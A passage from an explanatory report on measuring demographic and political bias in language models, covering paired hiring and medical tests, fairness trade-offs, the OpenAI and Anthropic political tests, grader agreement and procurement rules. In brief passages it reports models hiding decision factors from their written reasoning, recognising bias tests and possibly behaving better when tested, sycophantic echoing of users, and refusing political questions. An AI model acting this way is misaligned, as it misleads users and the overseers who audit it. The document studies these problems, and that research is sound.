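Here p is the selection rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists (the test's power). For a 5-point gap and a selection rate near 30%, the formula gives about 1,320 cases per group. A 1-point gap needs 25 times as many. With paired prompts and a flip rate of 9%, about 280 pairs are enough to detect the 5-point gap.

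The flip rate includes changes that demographics did not cause, because an unstable model also gives different answers to the same prompt. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* attributes any difference in diagnosis between the two members of a pair to the demographic change, which is correct only if the model is perfectly stable. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call the rate of changes without any change in the prompt the instability floor. They ran 16 invented medical cases repeatedly without changing the patient. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons, and the floors of the six models tested ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini.

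A flip rate close to the floor doesn't prove that a model is fair. Suppose a model prescribes an opioid to a certain patient with probability 0.3 under one name and 0.4 under another. Two runs under the first name disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, and two runs under the second disagree 48% of the time, so the average floor is 45%. One run under each name gives different answers 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of the time. The ten-point difference in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in general, the flip rate exceeds the floor by only the square of the difference in probability. They therefore recommend tests such as McNemar's, which use the direction of the flips.

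Young and Matthews (2026) found in *EQUITRIAGE* that a model that often changes its rating when the patient's sex changes does not necessarily favor one sex. They gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases, based on real visits to a Boston hospital, and asked them to rate urgency on a five-level scale. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs when the patient's sex changed, but almost equally often in each direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating less often, but it gave the less urgent rating to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man.

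### When groups differ in what they need

In a paired test, the two groups have identical qualifications or symptoms. Real groups of applicants and patients are not matched this way, which creates a conflict between measures of fairness. Suppose the share of patients who need urgent care, called the base rate, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, a model correctly marks 80% of the urgent patients as urgent and wrongly marks 10% of the others as urgent.

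| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Need urgent care | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly marked urgent | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly marked urgent | 5 | 8 |
| All marked urgent | 45 | 24 |
| Share of urgent marks that are correct | 89% | 67% |

The model has equal error rates for both groups, but it marks 45% of patients in group A as urgent and 24% in group B. To raise group B's rate to 45%, it would have to mark at least 25 non-urgent patients as urgent. It would then be wrong about at least 31% of the non-urgent patients in B, compared with 10% in A.

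This follows from simple algebra. If both groups have the same error rates, then

gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (share correctly marked − share wrongly marked)

In the example, 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.21. The result is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model marks urgent and non-urgent patients at the same rate, in which case the model is useless. The last row of the table shows another conflict, since an urgent mark is less reliable for patients in B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a predictor generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across groups whose base rates differ.

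The choice between these measures depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. In triage, an overlooked emergency is usually worse than an unnecessary examination, which is a reason to prioritize equal rates of missed emergencies. But equal error rates mean little if the record of who needed care is skewed, as it was in the American software that used health costs as a stand-in for illness. Different kinds of tests can also give conflicting results for the same system. DeepSeek-V3.1's triage ratings predicted hospital admission about equally well for women and men, although the model tended to disfavor women in the paired test.

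### Hiring

The best-known finding about human employers, a preference for white applicants, does not hold for most newer models. Among the 14 models in the study by Gao and colleagues, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, significantly favoured white names, by 2.12 percentage points. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Seven later models favoured Black names even after a correction for testing many models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.7 points), DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.0) and Llama-3.1-8B (3.0). Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and only one of the models dates from before 2024.

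The size of a gap also depends on what else the prompt contains. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps close to zero in simple résumé tests where the prompt warned the model against discrimination. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, and Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

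Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer checking the models' written reasoning for bias would have found no sign of it. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

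A model may also favour one group in one decision and another group in the next. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families to estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by about 1% to 3%. For GPT-4o-mini acting as an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

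Part of this gap came from the résumés' wording. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", imitating how people often describe men and women. In a smaller experiment on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. These results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because a model can favor women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them.

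The newest models in these hiring studies show the least bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. For shortlisting, the estimated gap was 0.2 points in favour of white applicants over Black applicants, but the 95% confidence interval included zero, running from 0.5 points in favour of white applicants to 0.2 points in favour of Black applicants. On a five-point rating scale, Black applicants had an advantage of about 0.05 points, which was not significant after correction.

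The study also shows how easily a tester can create a false result. With reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than white ones, but in that part of the experiment the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared scores for the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

### Medicine and care records

The largest medical experiment, published by Omar and colleagues in Nature Medicine in April 2025, produced some of the strongest evidence of bias. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from the researchers' institution, reports that the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations. They recommended scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as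 high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those labelled as low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that recommendations for mental health assessment rose six- to sevenfold for some LGBTQIA+ groups.

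These differences did not match what doctors would recommend. Changing the prompt reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found almost no evidence of such bias. The study tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 56 cases, varying the patient's race and sex. Some prompts stated these directly, while others signalled them only by name. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main panel was significant after correction, and any differences in pain ratings were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the first part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on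 that choice, the same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

These findings are compatible, because Omar and colleagues also varied income, housing and sexual orientation, which the pain study left out. They tested older models and different decisions, too. Two further experiments from 2026 found some differences by race and sex in newer models:

- *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. All three changed some recommendations when the prompt stated the patient's race or sex. The effects were statistically significant but tiny, at most 6% of the distance between two neighbouring answers on the scale.
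- *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared error rates. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed 286 cases, each in eight versions. With basic prompts there were ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, and Black patients were most often the ones with lower accuracy.

In the radiology experiment, the differences disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same instruction made four of the five models in the triage study flip more often. A prompt that reduces bias in one medical task may therefore increase it in another.

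Summaries are harder to compare than decisions because two fair summaries can use different words. Rickman examined summaries of care records for 617 older people in London, using a male and a female version of each record. He counted words about health, appearance and need, and used separate programs to score how positive the summaries sounded. He discarded one of these programs because it gave different scores to records that differed only in the person's sex.

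Llama 3, an open model from 2024, showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma, from the same year, described men's health problems more directly than women's. It used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman with the identical record had "health complications". The differences came mostly from information Gemma left out of the women's summaries, and it very rarely invented diagnoses. The study did not measure whether social workers would give women less care as a result, but a worker who reads only the summary would not know what was missing.

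### Objections to paired tests

A name can suggest a person's class, education, age or citizenship as well as their ethnicity, so a model that reacts to "distinctively Black" names might be responding to presumed income. Using many names helps to rule out effects peculiar to a single name, but not the effect of a class difference between the groups' names. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of ethnicity and class.

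Karvonen and Marks provide some evidence that race itself matters. They replaced the names with a mention of a historically Black or mainly white college, though the college could also signal prestige. Using a separate set of examples, they found a pattern in the models' internal calculations that corresponded to race, and neutralized it. The bias shrank substantially, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and that this had affected their outputs.

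Stating a person's race outright avoids the ambiguity of names but can produce a different answer. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled whether the user was Black or white by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The type of signal changed the answers more than the user's race did. The models' responses to Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when race was signalled the same way, but their responses to the same group correlated at only 0.66 across different types of signal. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even which group the bias favoured depended on the signal.

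Dialect can reveal bias that tests using names can miss. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and the other models tested rated writers of tweets in African American English as moderately less articulate than writers of standard English, but the difference in ratings for determination was negligible. A weakness of dialect tests is that they change the wording as well as the apparent speaker.

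Another objection is that models may recognize a test and behave better than usual. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names from different ethnic groups, and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of answers, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias. They had also ranked all four applicants equally every time. The models did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings are not evidence of either fairness or concealed preferences. When the applications also differed in quality, the models volunteered that it was a test only 2% of the time, so these disguised comparisons are more informative.

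The experiment by Karvonen and Marks supports the complaint that short prompts do not resemble real use, although even their longer prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Format also mattered in Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking test, where being listed first helped an applicant about as much as any demographic difference or more. Results from one country may also not hold in another. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes conflicting evidence from India, where one study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often and another found no significant effect of names that signal caste, gender or region.

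An employer learns most by testing the exact system it plans to use, with its own instructions and typical applications. Published scores are a poor substitute. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found that ten tests, applied to ten leading models, generally detected bias but disagreed on which models were worse.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2023). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

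The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and reports selection ratios. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this a narrow measure because it covers only one type of bias and leaves out other protected groups, such as older or disabled applicants. The audit also cannot distinguish unequal treatment from a difference in applicants' qualifications, which a paired test could do. The law sets no minimum ratio for tools.

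In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They also criticized the department for handling complaints inconsistently and rarely looking for violations on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

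## Measuring political slant

Political slant is harder to measure than hiring bias. A tester who swaps the name on a job application knows that the decision should stay the same, but people disagree about what a politically unslanted answer would look like. Testers have tried quizzes, word counts, sentiment scores and paired requests. In 2026 two tests produced nearly opposite results for OpenAI's models, probably in large part because their methods differed.

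### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. A popular example is the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate statements on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Their answers place them on an economic axis and a social axis. The method is cheap and easy to repeat.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, put questions from American opinion surveys to 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. Most leaned left or centre-left. Neither a model's size nor its openness did much to predict its leaning.

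The main objection to multiple-choice political tests is that users rarely make a chatbot pick from a fixed list. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Röttger and colleagues in which models gave substantively different answers when they had to choose one of four options than when they could write freely. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other features. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but their exact positions depended strongly on the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. The general lean is therefore better supported than the position from any single run.

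Forced choices can also exaggerate a model's political lean. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes an October 2026 test in which researchers made two models name a candidate in nearly 500 American midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of answers, while GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. A model with a weak preference can still make the same pick nearly every time, so these percentages don't show how strongly either model would favour a party in an ordinary answer.

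A quiz's authors also choose where its centre lies. If a model scores left of that centre, the model may be left of the voters, or the centre may be to their right.

### Combining several measures

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) averages the results of four methods to try to offset the weaknesses of each. The report, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, ranks 20 older chatbot models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

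- He compiled 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 typical of Republicans, such as "balanced budget". He then measured which party's usage the models' texts resembled more.
- GPT-4o-mini labelled the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- GPT-4o-mini also rated the sentiment of the models' texts about 290 public figures as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1).
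- Each model took three political quizzes ten times.

The four results are in different units, so Rozado converted each into a z-score before averaging them:

z = (model's result − average result) / standard deviation

All 20 models leaned left. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2b was the least slanted, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most, and GPT-4o came 17th. Because a z-score measures distance from the group average, the ranking shows which models were more slanted than others, but not how far any was from neutral. Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might change the order.

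Rozado checked the phrase count against ratings of news outlets' political bias by the company AllSides, and the two correlated at 0.80 across a million articles from 48 outlets. He also notes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican phrases such as "fiscal year", in which case a model that writes ordinary prose would look Democratic. The sentiment measure does not account for real differences in politicians' records.

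Rozado also tested base models, which have been pretrained but not turned into assistants. They leaned left only mildly, which suggests that post-training adds to the slant. But they often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger lean.

### Separating silence from slant

Many quizzes offer no way to decline a question. Wachter and colleagues let models answer in their own words and treated declining as a separate behaviour. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social policy and collected 105 answers to each statement from every model. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the answers into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

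To analyse the answers they used item response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each exam question together. The probability that a model declines statement *i* is

P(declines) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)))

(The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would produce impossible probabilities.) Here θ is the model's general tendency to decline, βᵢ is the level of θ at which it is equally likely to decline or answer, and αᵢ is how sharply the statement separates models that decline more from those that decline less. If αᵢ is 2, a model with θ one point above βᵢ declines the statement 88% of the time, and a model with θ one point below declines it 12% of the time. If αᵢ is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so responses to the statement are much weaker evidence of a model's tendency to decline. A second stage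 fits a similar statistical model to the remaining answers and places each AI model between left and right.

Wachter and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 declined to take a position 92.55% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 55.02% of the time. They also trained liberal and conservative versions of both models, and the liberal GPT-3.5 declined only 0.42% of the time. The ordinary models fell between their partisan versions. The researchers conclude that such models are less ideological than forced-choice tests suggest.

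This conclusion may be too generous. GPT-3.5's left–right position is based on about eight answered statements per run. Also, a model that won't answer when asked if it agrees with a tax cut can still write a one-sided essay about it, and essays are closer to what people ask models for.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI also criticised multiple-choice tests when it published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The test has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics: charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative. The neutral question about the Mexican border covers security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version describes the country as "being invaded".

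GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the replies for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes;
- escalating, by echoing and amplifying the user's political stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when there are several legitimate views and the user did not ask for only one;
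- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the two versions of GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. That figure refers to the average score, which could have fallen because there were fewer biased answers or just as many but milder ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity received some penalty, so zero is not a natural baseline for objectivity.

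Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Much of this bias resembles the sycophancy described earlier, and a test that used only neutral questions would have missed it.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers show any sign of political bias. "All answers" includes recipes, computer code and homework. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions, but does not state how rare they are, and the answer makes a great difference:

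share of political answers with bias = share of all answers with bias / share of answers that are political

If 0.01% of all answers are politically biased, that is 1% of political answers if 1% of all answers are political, or 10% if only 0.1% are. The estimate counts only what GPT-5 recognizes as bias.

The test covers only American English in detail. It leaves out web search because search relies on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. It therefore does not measure the preferences for certain news outlets or the gaps in online coverage described earlier, which particularly affect answers about current events.

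MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, complained that ChatGPT had given slanted answers to the group's neutral questions. One question asked for a single word on which party was more responsible for that year's government shutdown. This shows that a neutral tone does not guarantee a balanced answer, but requiring a one-word answer is again a forced choice.

### Anthropic's test

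A month later Anthropic published a paired-prompt test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It tests political views with the same method used on job applicants. The tester sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays for and against a policy. The test has 1,350 pairs, made from 150 American political topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and analyses.

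Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, compared the two answers in each pair. The grader chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful", and the software reads the probability the grader assigns to each choice. A pair counts as even-handed if "similarly helpful" has a probability above 0.5. The grader also rates each answer separately for refusal and for how much it acknowledges opposing views.

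| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic originally reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5's acknowledgement of opposing views and corrected the figure eleven days later. The company considers the first four models about equally even-handed.

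The scores are not fully comparable because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be balanced, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the scores.

The headline score also leaves out the direction of the unevenness. Sonnet 4.5's 94% means that about 81 pairs were uneven. The score would be the same whether 41 favoured the left and 40 the right, which would make the model erratic, or 78 favoured the left, which would make it biased in the sense used here. The cutoff can also hide a lean. If the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability of 0.6 in every pair and "the left-wing answer is better" the remaining 0.4, the model would score 100%. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test and count how many pairs favour each side.

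An answer can acknowledge opposing views too much. At the top of the grader's five-point scale, an answer contains so many qualifications that its position is hard to make out. Such an answer would not suit someone who asked for a persuasive essay.

### One pair in both tests

In response to OpenAI's two charged questions about the border, a model might give the liberal user three paragraphs on the cruelty of enforcement. It might tell the conservative user that "invaded" is a loaded word, then list reasons against using the army.

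OpenAI's grader would score each answer separately. It should penalize the first for escalation and one-sided coverage, and the second for dismissing the user and perhaps also for one-sided coverage. Anthropic's grader would compare the two answers and should rate the first as more helpful to the person who asked. If it assigned a probability of 0.70 to "A is better", 0.05 to "B is better" and 0.25 to "similarly helpful", the pair would count as uneven.

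The two tests disagree about a model that flatters everyone:

| The model's behaviour | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the liberal, corrects the conservative | Penalizes both answers | Uneven |
| Supports both users equally strongly | Penalizes both answers | Even-handed |
| Gives both users the same balanced account | Little or no penalty | Even-handed |
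| Refuses both | Penalizes both refusals | Probably even-handed, but with two refusals on the separate measure |

Anthropic's main score would not detect the sycophantic model in the second row, although its measure of opposing views would give a hint. OpenAI's test, by contrast, grades each answer separately, so it can miss a difference in the quality of the arguments between two answers that are each acceptable.

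### The grader as an instrument

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader by having other models grade a sample of 250 pairs for each model tested. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time and with GPT-5 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time.

These figures look better than they are, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who nearly always answer "similar" will agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

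κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each call 25 of 250 pairs uneven. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.55, which matches the value Anthropic reports for Claude and GPT-5. The graders would both call only 15 pairs uneven, and each would reject ten of the other's 25 findings of bias.

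According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex, or in which one side received noticeably stronger arguments, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Both readings of the instructions are defensible, but Llama 4's score of 66% clearly depends on which model is grading. Anthropic also reports a correlation of 0.86 between the two graders' overall even-handedness scores for the models. With six models, one of them far below the rest, that correlation does little to show whether the graders would rank the other five in the same order.

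Models may also favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a more direct problem for OpenAI's test than for Anthropic's, because GPT-5 gave absolute scores to its own answers and to those of older models. In Anthropic's test, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a preference for Claude's style should help both equally, and Claude ranked Gemini and Grok slightly above itself. Neither design protects against a bias that the grader shares with the model being tested, because a grader trained on similar text and feedback may treat a slanted phrase as normal.

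Human raters from both sides of politics could expose such blind spots. Two models with the same slant will agree with each other when grading, so agreement between models can't expose them. Graders are also easier to check when their task is narrow. Wachter and colleagues asked theirs only how strongly an answer agreed with a statement, which takes less political judgement than deciding whether the answer is biased.

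### Independent tests of 2026 models

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six models with more than two dozen political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in at most 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the results remained fairly stable between runs.

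AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%. Grok 4.3 gave the most right-leaning answers, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than wholly right-leaning ones. The same was true of Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative.

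OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test did not resemble normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. The word limit probably pushed models towards a single argument, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini presented both sides in 30 words. The small number of questions is a more serious limitation. Even with 30 questions, a result of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 94%.

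By contrast, a Swedish study found that five of six models usually stayed near the middle of Swedish politics. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes how researchers gave Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral, GPT and Grok 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. They classified about 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions in that autumn's election campaign. GPT, the most slanted model in the Post's test, wrote mostly neutral texts. Grok deviated from the middle on migration, crime and gender.

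The tests differ in country, length of answer and probably model version, so they do not isolate the cause of the disagreement. The standard of comparison must account for some of it. The Post counted support for single-payer health care as left-leaning, for instance, but in Sweden, which has long had publicly funded care, the same view would hardly place anyone on the left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) makes the standard explicit by having models vote on real parliamentary motions and plotting them on the same map as the parties. This ties the result to actual politics, but it again limits the models to a forced choice.

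### What counts as neutral

These differences reflect three ideas of neutrality. Under Anthropic's test, a model is neutral if it treats opposing sides equally well. Many political disputes depend on values, and a company whose product millions of people use has no special authority to settle them. Testers can also check equal treatment without first deciding who is right. Users seem to want it too. In the original Dartmouth and Stanford study, which surveyed 10,000 Americans, people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's view. However, it is hard to decide which disputes have two respectable sides. Gemini argued both sides even on whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, while no other model argued in favor.

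Others think a model's answers should above all match the evidence. If one party claims that crime rose and reliable figures show that it fell, an answer that gives both claims equal weight distorts information. On this view, an accurate model may look partisan whenever one side is wrong more often, and making it look balanced would make it less accurate. But evidence settles fewer political questions than people tend to think. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers, told the Post that for most of them "you have to add your values on top" of the facts.

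A third standard is the middle of public opinion, and the Swedish study used a version of it based on parties. It gives testers a reference point that neither they nor the developer invented, and it prevents a fringe position from being given half of every answer. It also reveals slants that insiders may not notice, as when GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have long supported. However, the public can be wrong about facts, and its middle differs between countries and shifts between elections, so a model could become biased by this standard without changing.

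Many scholars think complete neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is also a position and tends to help the stronger side. That is a good reason to distrust any single neutrality score, but testers can still judge different parts of an answer by different standards. They can check factual claims against evidence and check whether arguments about values get equal treatment. Public opinion is most useful for deciding which positions to include.

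### American procurement rules

The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", combines two of these standards. Models must be truthful, prioritizing accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

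Because of the word "intentionally", a lean that came from the training text by accident might satisfy the part about developers, and because of the word "see", so might a deliberate lean that the company disclosed. All the tests above measure what models write, so none can show what a developer intended.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. New contracts for language models must require compliance, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may ask for more, such as system prompts or the results of bias tests, which could include prompt pairs on political topics. The memo sets no pass mark for these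 tests, and Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. It expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

The rules are now stricter at some agencies than at others. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued template contract language and reminded its buyers that compliance is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first tightened its wording and later loosened it. The tightening came between two drafts. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure unbiased AI, and the June draft required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block.

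After industry objected, GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the final clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a departure from GSA's normal regulations, and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that formal rulemaking will follow. The executive order and Vought's memo still apply to agencies.

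GSA's clause states its principles less strictly but gives the government more power to check compliance. Agencies may run their own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report any material change that materially increases bias within seven days. An agency that tests with 30-word answers and a contractor that tests with full essays could easily disagree about whether such a change has happened.

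## Why the same question gets different answers, and how the variation is measured

The agency and the contractor could disagree even if they ran the same test, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The main causes are that software picks tokens partly at random, computers round numbers, and people phrase the same question in different ways. Providers also change their models, which later sections cover. Anyone who wants to show that a model has become more biased or less accurate first has to know how much its answers vary when the model has not changed.

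### Random choice of tokens

At ordinary temperatures, the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so two long answers to the same question are rarely identical. Even if the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step, a 100-token answer will consist entirely of most likely tokens in only about 37% of runs (0.99¹⁰⁰). Many of the differences affect only the phrasing. For example, "You could get £100" and "You may be entitled to £100" give the claimant the same information. The random choice matters more when the token carries the content, such as the first digit of the sum.

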